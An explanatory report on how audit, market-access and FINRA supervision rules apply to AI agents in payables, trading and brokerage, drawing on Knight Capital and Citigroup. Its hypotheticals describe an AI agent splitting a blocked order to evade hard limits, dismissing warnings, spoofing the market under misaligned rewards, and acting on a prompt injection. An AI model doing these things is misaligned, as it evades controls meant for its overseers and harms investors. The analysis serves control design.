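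Auditors search the ledger for journal entries that might conceal fraud, such as those posted at odd hours, by people who seldom post, or with little explanation. An AI agent posts at all hours, under one name, and with a fluent explanation every time, so those filters flag either all of its entries or none. A controller who wanted to inflate profits could also tell the AI agent to post a false entry, and the ledger would show only the AI agent's name. Auditors are supposed to consider whether managers can override controls in this way, so they would want a log of who gave each instruction. They would accept an entry that leads back to an order, a receipt and an invoice, but reject one supported only by text that the AI agent wrote.

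Errors in matching can also affect the year-end accounts even when no money has moved. Companies record an estimated debt, called an accrual, for goods they have received but not yet been billed for. Uniqus points out that this estimate may come from the same records that the payables AI agent processes. If the agent assigns a December delivery to January, the year-end accounts understate the company's debts. In an example from COSO, a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, and an AI system that estimates costs from past invoices stops recording the monthly expense. Staff catch the omission by comparing the month with earlier ones, a check that does not depend on the AI system.

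Finally, the auditor needs evidence that the control worked. AS 2201 ranks the main kinds from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. Asking is never enough on its own. Asking an AI agent why it approved an invoice is at best the weakest kind of evidence, because a model can give a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The auditor would prefer to repeat the match, which is possible only if the company has kept the documents as they were at the time and a record of what the agent did.

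Under AS 2201, auditors may not infer that a control works from the fact that they found no misstatements. The company needs to know which version of the AI agent handled each invoice so that it can tell which payments to recheck if a version turns out to be faulty.

### Several AI agents and a forbidden combination

The manufacturer might respond by dividing the work among several AI agents, each in its own system, with an orchestrator to assign the tasks.

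| AI agent | What it may do itself | What it can cause to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier service | Edit supplier records | The same |
| Payables | Match, approve up to $50,000, post | The same |
| Treasury | Release approved payments | The same |
| Orchestrator | Assign tasks to the other three | All of the above |

A fraudster, posing as the pump supplier, emails false bank details. The orchestrator passes the email to the supplier service AI agent, which updates the supplier's record. The orchestrator then sends the supplier's genuine invoice to the payables AI agent, which finds that everything matches and approves it. The treasury AI agent pays the false account in the record. Each agent stays within its access rights, and none can both edit a supplier's record and pay the supplier.

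A normal access review checks each user's rights against a list of forbidden pairs, such as editing supplier records and releasing payments. It would find no conflict here. The orchestrator looks especially harmless because it has no rights in the supplier, payables or bank systems.

To find the conflict, the reviewer has to work out what each AI agent can do itself and what it can cause other agents to do. If one AI agent can instruct another, and the second will act without an independent check, the reviewer adds the second's rights to the first's. The reviewer repeats this until there are no more rights to add, then looks for forbidden pairs. In the table, the orchestrator ends up with every forbidden pair. A phone call from an employee to the supplier before any change of bank details would break this chain of instructions, because the orchestrator cannot make that check pass.

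Human clerks in three departments could fall for the same fraudulent email, but none of them could complete the fraud alone, whereas someone who can change or manipulate an orchestrator's single set of instructions may be able to.

*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), written for the accounting firm PwC, describes a larger example. At an unnamed technology company, AI agents in four systems close sales, record revenue, buy outside services and set sales commissions. All the agents pass their access reviews. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 sales on which the commission was larger than the profit margin after the cost of outside services.

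The example reads more like an illustration than a case history, and separation of duties is only part of what failed. Overpaying commission is bad business, but the accounts can still be right if the company records it properly. The more serious accounting problem is that the company recorded revenue before it could see the related costs. Nobody was responsible for reviewing each sale as a whole, and four human departments could have made the same mistake, though probably more slowly.

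PwC's advice is sound. Companies should give each transaction an identifier that follows it through every system, check for conflicts across the whole chain, and apply the same access and change controls to the orchestrator as to any financially important system. They should also keep a list of all their AI agents, including those that staff have built without telling the IT department.

KPMG also suggests that management ask whether the AI agents follow a fixed sequence or an orchestrator chooses the path as it goes. A reviewer can check a fixed sequence completely, but if an orchestrator chooses the path, it is safer to assume that any combination it can reach will eventually happen.

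### Why one good test is not enough

For conventional software, auditors can use a shortcut that AS 2201 calls benchmarking. They test an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, they can conclude without retesting that the control still works, provided the company's controls over software changes and access are still effective and the program itself has not changed.

An AI agent undermines the shortcut in two ways. The first is that its output varies, so one correct answer proves little. An AI agent that mishandles 2% of invoices will pass a single test 98% of the time, and it has about a 60% chance of getting through 25 tests without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below some rate p, an auditor needs n tests with no errors, where

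(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the test invoices resemble those the AI agent will process later. A sample of ordinary invoices may contain no scanned faxes or other rare types, so the test could miss the agent's failures on them. Uniqus therefore recommends a test set with extra rare, large and hostile cases, some of which the developers never see. It also suggests running the agent alongside the existing process before it makes entries in the ledger, and setting the pass mark before the results arrive, because people tend to lower it when a deadline is near.

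A few errors would not necessarily make the control ineffective, because AS 2201 does not require controls to work perfectly every time. COSO suggests that companies set acceptable ranges for several measures of an AI system's performance. It is unclear what error rate an auditor would tolerate.

The other difficulty is that the model may change. AS 2201 regards purchased software as especially suitable for benchmarking if the customer cannot modify it, because such software rarely changes. The customer also cannot modify a model that runs on the supplier's computers, but the supplier can, sometimes without changing the model's name. Uniqus advises companies to use a fixed version where the supplier offers one. Otherwise they should regularly run the same known cases, several times each, and compare the answers with earlier ones. Any difference needs investigating, although it may not reveal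 what changed or when.

Timing can make this worse, because management's assessment covers the controls as they stand on the last day of the fiscal year. Suppose the supplier withdraws a model on December 10 and the company's year ends on December 31. The company has three weeks to show that the new version works. At 10,000 invoices a year, the new version will handle nearly 600 in that time, enough for a decent sample. But if it also prepares the monthly accruals, it will do so only once before the year ends, and an auditor may well decide that once is too few. For the audit of the accounts themselves, an auditor who wants to rely on the control for the whole year has to test the old version too. The old version may be impossible to rerun, so the company's records have to be good enough for the auditor to test it from them alone.

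When a company's accounting system includes an outside firm's service, the auditor often relies on a SOC 1 report, in which the supplier describes its controls and the supplier's own auditor tests them and gives an opinion. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of AI agents, and that certificates for AI governance generally do not address the risks in a particular accounting process. It suggests checking whether the report has separate control objectives for AI agents or only general ones for the whole system. The company's staff may have to perform any missing checks themselves.

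This testing is expensive, and the cheapest solution is often to give the AI agent a smaller role. If an ordinary program does the final three-way match, the auditor can benchmark that program and does not have to rely on the AI agent's arithmetic. The company still has to test whatever the program cannot check, such as whether the AI agent charged the pumps to the right account.

### What the chief executive can still certify

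Li argues that AI agents create a deeper problem than the need for extra testing. In Li's account, sections 302 and 404 assume that humans design, operate and monitor the controls, that each control has an identifiable operator, and that auditors can reconstruct the evidence. If important parts of financial reporting depend on decisions that are opaque, variable or impossible to reconstruct, the chief executive's certification may offer less assurance than it appears to.

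Chaudhry and Saxena take the opposite view, that generative AI needs only a "deliberate extension" of the controls companies already have, not a separate framework. Uniqus, the consultancy they work for, also writes that AI agents in finance are not a new control problem. Uniqus sells advice on extending those controls, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument has some force. Chief executives have never known what their clerks were thinking. Clerks are also inconsistent, and many have left by the time an auditor has questions. The certification relies on checks of their work, and companies can check an AI agent's work too.

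The reply seems right for the pump invoice. Anyone with the order, the receipt and the invoice can work out whether the company should have paid $48,000, so how the AI agent reached its answer matters little. If the company keeps those documents and someone independent repeats enough of the matches, the chief executive has about as much reason for confidence as before.

Li's objection is much stronger where there is no independent answer to compare against. Chaudhry and Saxena themselves describe a scenario in which a property company uses AI to classify a complicated lease, and the AI system invents the interest rate. The reviewer has little to go on except the system's own reasoning, which looks plausible, and does not know enough about lease accounting to notice the error. As a result, the company leaves $22 million of assets and a similar amount of debt off its balance sheet until the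 annual audit.

Uniqus suggests that for significant judgments, reviewers should write down what they expect before reading the AI agent's rationale. This would help a reviewer who could have estimated the interest rate without the agent. It would help much less at a company that has dismissed its lease accountants because the agent does their work, and that company's chief executive would find it harder to explain the basis for the certification.

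## An AI agent that places orders: pre-trade limits after Knight Capital

The chief executive of a US broker must sign a separate certification about the orders the firm sends to exchanges. The underlying rule is stricter than the accounting rules in that it requires controls that block a bad order before it reaches the market. These controls work the same way whether a trader, an ordinary program or an AI agent sent the order. Two expensive failures that did not involve AI show what can happen when such a control is missing or a busy person can click past it.

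### The market access rule

Stock exchanges accept orders only from their members, so most investors trade through a member broker. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) created Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which makes these brokers responsible for controlling the orders they send. The rule applies to a broker's own trades, trades it places for customers, and orders customers send directly under the broker's identification. It also covers alternative trading systems, which match buyers and sellers outside the exchanges, according to the reprint in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*.

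Under the general duty in clause (b), the broker's controls and its procedures for supervising staff must be "reasonably designed" to handle the risks of its access, including financial and regulatory ones. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls.

Clause (c) requires controls that stop any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold the broker set in advance. The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. The broker has to check price and size over short periods as well as order by order, since a hundred small orders in a minute can do as much harm as one large one. Other controls in the clause must be reasonably designed to ensure compliance with every regulation that applies to market access. They include restricting the trading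 systems to people and accounts the broker has approved.

Clause (d) puts all of this under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker must set its own limits even if its hedge fund customer already has excellent ones. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff let a broker hand over specific regulatory controls by contract, but only if the customer is also a broker, is better placed to operate them and is not trading for its own account.

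Under clause (e), the broker must review its controls regularly, and at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with clauses (b) and (c). The rule gives no dollar figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds and must be able to defend them.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to various exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the router sent millions of orders by mistake. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the error to 2003.

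In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its order router's servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In July 2012 Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

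When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag and ran Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused Power Peg to run on those servers too.

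The SEC found violations of clauses (b), (c) and (e). Knight checked orders for errors before they reached the router, so it missed errors the router introduced. It had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That kind of check would also have stopped Citibank's Revlon wires. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop an order. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

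Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In earlier reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had also certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and the SEC counted this as a violation even though the wording was accidental.

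Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading loss was nearly forty times that amount.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Citigroup's London broker had automatic limits on May 2, 2022, but traders could dismiss most of them. That day, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units, and each unit cost about $7,684. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

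The screen also had a field that normally showed the basket's value, but a price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The trader expected to see 58,000,000, saw −58,000,000, and carried on.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard limits, which traders call "hard blocks", and those orders were stopped. The rest were "soft blocks", and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block, which applied to any basket over $100 million, should have displayed the basket's total value, but its message said only that market data was missing. A final window showed that orders worth about $196 billion were still going ahead, and the trader clicked "OK".

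| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

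A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader noticed the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. The usual monitoring team was on leave, the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders, and another team's system had filtered out most of the suspensions.

The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion, but the firm had never extended it to London. London did have a hard limit on single orders, but at $2 billion it was too high to be much use. Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident.

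The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33,880,000. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules (11KBW, 2024). The PRA also objected in its *Final Notice* (2024) that Citigroup had tested each system separately but never tested how an order moves through all of them. That criticism matters for AI agents because they often work across several systems. A week later, Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German firm €12,975,000, also for lacking effective controls on erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

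### An AI agent with a $5 million cap

Suppose a fund lets an AI agent choose shares and send the orders through a broker. The broker sets two hard limits, $5 million for any single order and $50 million for a day's orders, with buys and sells added together. A small program between the AI agent and the exchange calculates each order's value, adds it to the day's total, and rejects the order if it would exceed either limit.

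The AI agent decides to buy $500,000 worth of a $50 stock, which is 10,000 shares. It makes the Citigroup trader's mistake and enters 500,000 as the number of shares, so the order is worth $25 million and the program rejects it. The program would reject the same order whatever caused the error, whether it came from a tired trader, Power Peg, or an AI agent that had read a prompt injection on a news site.

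The second limit, the $50 million cap, would contain a fault like Knight's. If the AI agent sends the same $4.9 million order repeatedly, the program lets ten through, for a total of $49 million, and stops the eleventh. (A check for duplicates should stop the loop sooner.) Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or nearly $150 million a minute. At that pace, it would have reached a $50 million cap in about 20 seconds. Knight lost roughly 7% of the value of its positions. The same percentage of $49 million is $3.4 million, a painful loss but one that would put few funds out of business. A firm of Knight's size would have needed a much higher cap, but one in proportion to its business would still have limited its loss.

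The caps are less secure against an AI agent that tries to get around them. To finish its task after the rejection, the agent might divide the $25 million into six orders of just under $4.2 million each, all of which would pass. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market supervisors, holds that traders should not be able to evade a hard limit by splitting a blocked order. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* takes this to mean that firms need cumulative checks. The broker could add an hourly cap for each stock, or block further orders in a stock after a rejection until a person has reviewed the rejection.

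A cap can also fail if the program counts only completed trades. Suppose the AI agent has already traded $45 million and sends three $4 million orders at the same moment. The program checks each order against the same $45 million total, lets all three through, and the day ends at $57 million. Knight's position limits had this weakness because they ignored orders still waiting in the market. The program must also reject any order whose value it cannot calculate. Citigroup's basket warning lost its most useful figure when the price feed failed.

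Pre-trade limits don't work if the AI agent can change them. When a fund's AI agent sends orders through an outside broker, clause (d) largely prevents this because it gives the broker sole control of the limits. When a broker runs the agent itself, the broker controls both the agent and the limits, and clause (d) does not explicitly require it to keep them separate. But it would be hard to call a limit "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders if the agent sending the orders could raise it.

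Dismissible warnings are a harder case. The trader did not read all 711 of Citigroup's warnings. An AI agent could do so in seconds, but it might also find reasons to dismiss them. For example, a language model could conclude from the message about missing market data that the warnings were a technical fault. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as typing the order in again. That may make a human stop and think, but an AI agent can retype an order instantly without reconsidering it. For soft warnings to be effective with an AI agent, a broker should probably send them to a person and hold the order until that person answers.

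### Orders that pass every limit

The two caps restrict how much an AI agent can trade, but they do not check whether it should be trading at all. A $2 million order passes even if the agent buys the wrong company's shares or sells instead of buying. So does a series of $20,000 orders in speculative stocks for a customer who will need the money for a house next spring. The rules on how brokerages supervise their staff and accounts cover whether such orders suit the customer and whether the customer permitted them.

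Manipulation is a more serious problem for the market. In "spoofing", a trader enters orders they intend to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. Suppose the AI agent wants to sell 40,000 shares at about $50. It first enters three buy orders of $4 million each, slightly below the market price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The AI agent sells at $50.10, then cancels the three buy orders. It has gained $4,000, no order exceeded $5 million, and the four orders totaled about $14 million. If cancelled orders still count toward the daily cap, it can do this three times a day. If they don't, it can do it 19 times.

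An AI agent might do this without being asked if its instructions reward it for good prices and it discovers that this works. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that FINRA lists misaligned rewards among the risks of AI agents. Proving manipulation often depends on proving intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts if the fund's managers did not know what the agent was doing.

In principle, the market access rule covers manipulation, because a broker's controls must ensure compliance with regulations that include the federal securities laws. But a program that checks one order at a time can hardly detect a pattern that depends on what the sender does next, so brokers look for such patterns afterwards. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page mentions supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative trading patterns alongside tests of financial limits. These reviews can lead to a penalty or the end of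 an AI agent's access, but by then other investors have already traded at the false price.

A broker's limits also cover only the orders sent through that broker. A fund with accounts at four brokers, each with a $50 million daily cap, can trade $200 million a day. If fifty funds use the same AI model and it misreads an announcement, each fund can stay within its cap while together they move the price a long way.

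### Testing and kill switches in Europe

The EU's main rules on this subject are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. UK firms follow a version that Britain kept after leaving the EU. RTS 6 requires much the same limits as the US rule, including price ranges, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. It also requires a control that would have directly addressed Knight's Power Peg failure. This "throttle" shuts down a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

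RTS 6 has much more detailed requirements than the US rule for the period before an algorithm starts trading. The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from the live one and check that it does not behave in unintended ways or add to disorder in a stressed market. A person chosen by senior management must authorize its release and any substantial update. The firm must set limits beforehand on how many instruments the algorithm may trade, on how many exchanges, and how large its orders and positions may be. It must also record who made and who approved each later change to the algorithm. The SEC reached a similar result in the Knight case by treating the lack of proper procedures for releasing code as a violation of clause (b). FINRA also requires people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, which may well include an employee who rewrites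 an AI agent's trading instructions.

The kill switch is the other main addition. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm and trader responsible for each one. ESMA adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough to cancel them. One decision was not enough for the Citigroup trader. Cancelling orders does not stop an AI agent from sending new ones, so the firm also needs a way to cut off the agent's access. A kill switch also cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought before someone used it.

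RTS 6 specifies more often than the US rule that a human must act. If a firm's own limits block an order, the firm may send it only in exceptional circumstances, for that one trade, after the risk management function has verified it and a "designated individual" has authorized it. This is a form of four-eyes approval, and an AI agent cannot be the designated individual. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must also monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event.

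### Recent guidance on AI in trading

RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the existing rules apply. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer decides the timing, price, quantity or any other detail of an order except where to send it. A firm therefore cannot avoid RTS 6 by having a trader approve each of its AI agent's orders. Software that only suggests an investment to a trader falls outside the definition, provided the execution is not algorithmic either.

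ESMA treats hard limits as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. A warning that the trading desk can override does not count as a hard limit. Traders may not override a hard limit, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limit itself with its risk and compliance staff involved.

The passages on change and explanation are harder for AI agents to satisfy. ESMA suggests retesting after a firm retrains or modifies a machine learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that rents its model from a supplier remains fully responsible, so it needs to know when the supplier changes the model. It must also be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. ESMA expects algorithms to be explainable, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm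 CMS, notes that many AI tools may not be. A firm could probably explain what data an AI agent receives, what it may trade and how it behaved in tests, but not why it made a particular trade. The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because trading is not among its high-risk uses.

In 2025, the UK's FCA published a review of firms that trade with their own money. The review created no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys. CMS's *FCA* summary reports that the FCA found significant variation in compliance with RTS 6. Some firms had therefore not fully met the standard for conventional algorithms before AI agents arrived.

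FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA asks firms to consider monitoring which systems an AI agent can reach, logging its actions and decisions, restricting what it may do, and deciding where a human has to be involved. These suggestions set no fixed limits, but a broker that adopted none of them would still have to block the $25 million order under Rule 15c3-5.

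## An AI agent inside a brokerage: supervision rules written for named people

Pre-trade limits do not catch a small order that the customer never wanted. Brokers guard against that mainly through supervision, in which qualified people oversee what the firm does with customers' accounts. Most of the supervision rules come from FINRA, a not-for-profit body that nearly every US broker dealing with the public has to join. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, but it can't change its rules alone, and it explains in its policy agenda of October 2026 that every proposed change goes to the SEC. The rules bind member firms and their staff, and FINRA can fine people or bar them from the industry.

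### Supervision under Rule 3110

The main rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must write down its procedures, keep them current and enforce them. It must also assign every registered employee to a supervisor. The procedures must provide for a registered principal (a supervisor qualified for that role) to review all the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review.

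Notes attached to the rule allow a risk-based system that concentrates on the trades most likely to involve a violation, so a registered principal does not have to study every trade. An AI agent could do much of the sorting, but the review itself is still the registered principal's job. Ruppert lists agents that look for market manipulation and insider trading among the types that firms are beginning to explore.

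Rule 3110 has its own form of separation of duties. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, report to anyone they supervise, or have that person decide their pay or employment. A firm that is too small to comply must document why it can't and how its arrangement still meets the general duty to supervise.

This bar applies to "associated persons". The term covers a firm's managers, employees and contractors who do equivalent work, according to FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the 2001 Amendments to Broker-Dealer Books and Records*. An AI agent is not a person, so the bar doesn't literally prevent a firm from having one AI agent review another's work, but it may still apply to the people involved. Suppose a registered principal writes the instructions for an AI agent that places customers' orders, then reviews those orders. If the agent is merely an instrument, its orders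 closely resemble the principal's own activity, and someone else should review them.

The general duty to supervise also covers "each associated person", which leaves out an AI agent. This gap matters less because the firm must have procedures for each type of business it engages in and for all its transactions, whoever or whatever carried them out.

### Who has to register

FINRA Rule 1210 requires people who work in a firm's securities business to register, which usually means passing exams. Registered principals generally take a further exam. Before applying to register someone, the firm must investigate their character, reputation, qualifications and experience. SEC Rule 17a-3 (eCFR, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires the firm to record each associated person's date of birth, Social Security number, ten-year business history and certain arrests.

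A language model might well pass the exams, but it has no past for the firm to investigate, and barring it from the industry would be pointless if the firm could install another copy. So an AI agent cannot register, and the practical question is which people must register because of what it does. FINRA's Rule 1220 covers the designers of trading algorithms and also "operations professionals", who include managers responsible for opening accounts and paying out customers' money, and people who approve the business requirements for the systems involved. A manager who decides what an account-opening AI agent may do is probably an operations professional.

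### Where the text requires a human

The strictest wording concerns discretion, a broker's power to decide what to buy or sell for a customer. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* allows a broker to use discretion only if the customer has given prior written authorization to "a stated individual or individuals" and the firm has accepted the account in writing. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22* describes an earlier proposal that would have changed the wording to a named natural person. The current rule keeps the old phrase, but the difference matters little because Rule 17a-3 separately requires the dated signature of "each natural person" who receives discretion.

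| Step | Words in the current rule | Can an AI agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Review the firm's transactions (Rule 3110) | "a registered principal" | It can help, but not replace the reviewer |
| Approve an account record (Rule 17a-3) | "approved or accepted by a principal" | No |
| Hold discretion (Rule 3260) | "a stated individual or individuals" | No |
| Sign for that discretion (Rule 17a-3) | "each natural person" | No |
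| Approve a discretionary order (Rule 3260) | "the member or the person duly designated" | Arguable |
| Enter a customer's order (Rule 17a-3) | "any other person who entered or accepted the order" | Yes, but the record may name nobody |

Of the approval requirements, the one for discretionary orders has the loosest wording. It refers to "the member," which is the brokerage company, so a firm could argue that it approves orders through its software. That argument would do little for the firm, because the approval must be prompt and in writing, the firm must also review the account often for excessive trading, and Rule 3110 still requires a registered principal's review.

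Rule 17a-3 defines a principal as "any individual" registered as a principal or "any other person" with delegated supervisory responsibility over staff. The second phrase is broader, but an AI agent is not a person of any kind, so the firm cannot appoint it as a principal.

### Whether prompts, tool calls and model versions are records

Rule 17a-3 requires a record of each order that shows its terms, the account, the times of receipt and entry, and the employee responsible for the account, if there is one. The record must also identify anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80* explains that these details help regulators determine whether particular individuals are violating sales practice rules.

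Firms may use an identification code instead of a name, provided they can tell a regulator who the person is. A firm could give its AI agent a code too, but that code would identify software rather than a person. The code would be more useful if the firm also recorded which employee was responsible for the agent that day.

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order records and business communications, including internal ones, for three years. They must keep their main ledgers for six years, and customer account records for six years after the account closes. Since amendments in 2022, electronic records must either be unalterable or carry an audit trail that shows each change, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual made it.

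Neither rule mentions prompts or AI models, so what a firm must keep depends on what the material does:

- **Customers' messages to an AI agent, and its replies.** These are business communications, and the firm should keep them like any others.
- **Employees' prompts.** Rule 17a-3 covers any "instruction, given or received for the purchase or sale of a security", which plausibly includes a prompt telling an AI agent to sell a fund. A prompt asking it to summarize a report is much less likely to count.
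- **Tool calls.** These are the commands with which an AI agent operates other software. The resulting order or payment must appear in the firm's books, but the rules do not name the command itself. It may nevertheless be the best evidence of what the AI agent did.
- **Model versions.** Nothing in either rule expressly requires a firm to record them.

A registered principal's review of trades needs written evidence, and the word "approved" next to 600 trades would be weak evidence. If the principal relies on an AI agent's report during the review, the firm would be wise to keep that report too.

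### FINRA's advice and FINRA's rules

The *GenAI* section of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report suggests ways to fill some of these gaps. Monitoring "may include" storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. The report lists agents acting without human approval as a risk, along with the authority and auditability problems that Ruppert also raises, but it doesn't prohibit any of this. Firms "may wish to consider" whether AI agents need their own supervisory processes.

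Ruppert's January 2026 post is even more careful. It mentions AI agents that execute trades with "varying levels of human oversight" but does not specify how much oversight is enough, and it carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. The law firm Snell & Wilmer goes further in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), arguing that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can act. FINRA's position is that its existing rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply. The two views may lead to much the same result for a firm whose AI agent starts sending orders, since the rules on orders then apply to the agent's work.

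FINRA's next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, is more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the report's suggested practices include giving AI agents narrow access, keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail, and making clear who can shut them down. The suggestions are not binding, but a firm that ignores all of them may find it harder to show that its supervisory system is reasonably designed. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

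FINRA is also drafting guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools. It held a roundtable in September 2026, and its October agenda gives no firm publication date. A separate proposal from July, described in Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026), would modernize how firms review their communications with retail customers. FINRA plans to file it with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. Discretionary accounts do not appear on the agenda, so the requirement for a stated individual seems likely to remain for now.

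The SEC under its chairman, Paul Atkins, is pursuing what it calls a "back to basics" enforcement agenda, and supervision and recordkeeping are among a broker's most basic duties. Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, warns brokers not to take the agenda as a change in what regulators care about.

### A firm's AI agent opens an account and sends $30,000

Suppose a brokerage uses its own AI agent to serve customers. A new customer applies for an account through the firm's website. The agent checks the identity documents, asks about income and investment goals, and completes the account record.

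The firm does not need a human salesperson for this. Rule 17a-3 requires the signature of the associated person responsible for the account "if any", and FINRA has confirmed in its answers on the rule that a firm need not assign one. A registered principal must still approve the record, so the AI agent can replace the salesperson but not the approver. The rule does not specify how carefully the principal must review the record, and someone who approves 400 accounts in four hours spends an average of 36 seconds on each.

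A month later, the customer asks the AI agent to send $30,000 to an outside bank. Rule 3110 requires the firm to have procedures for such transfers, including a documented method of "customer confirmation, notification, or follow-up", but it does not require a registered principal to release each transfer. So the AI agent could send the money and notify the customer afterwards, if the firm's procedures allowed it.

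That may not be enough if the request comes from a thief with the customer's password. The thief could first ask the AI agent to change the postal and email addresses on file, then request the transfer, and the notice about the $30,000 would go to the thief. Rule 3110 also requires a documented confirmation or notice for each change to a customer's details, and Rule 17a-3 requires the firm to send notice of an address change to the old address. But the firm has 30 days to send it, and by then the money would probably be gone.

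A sensible firm would not let the same AI agent change contact details and send money. It would also hold outgoing transfers for a few days after a change of address, unless an employee reached the customer on the old phone number. FINRA's December 2026 suggestions go further and would keep the agent out of the systems for both tasks. The agent could still prepare the address change and the transfer, but an employee would have to enter them.

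The customer may need to sell investments to raise the money. If the customer tells the AI agent to sell 1,500 shares of a particular bond fund, the agent can choose when to sell, because Rule 3260 exempts decisions about price and time for "a definite amount of a specified security". The exemption normally lasts only until the end of that business day. If the customer instead asks the agent to sell whatever makes sense, the choice of investment is discretionary, and the customer must first authorize a named individual in writing. The firm could name a human representative who considers the agent's proposal and decides. If the representative never sees the proposal, the arrangement would hardly serve the rule's purpose, even though it would meet the formal requirement.

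The firm needs a registered principal responsible for supervising this type of business, preferably someone other than the person who configured the AI agent. Its books must contain the approved account record, the order, a note if the order was discretionary, a record of the $30,000 payment, and the messages to and from the customer. Recording the agent's tool calls and model version as well would make it much easier to investigate a mistake.

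The AI agent also needs its own login. In its December 2026 report, FINRA describes criminals who steal representatives' logins to the platforms of clearing firms, which process trades for other brokers. Each login gives access to every account the representative handles, and an AI agent using it would have the same access.

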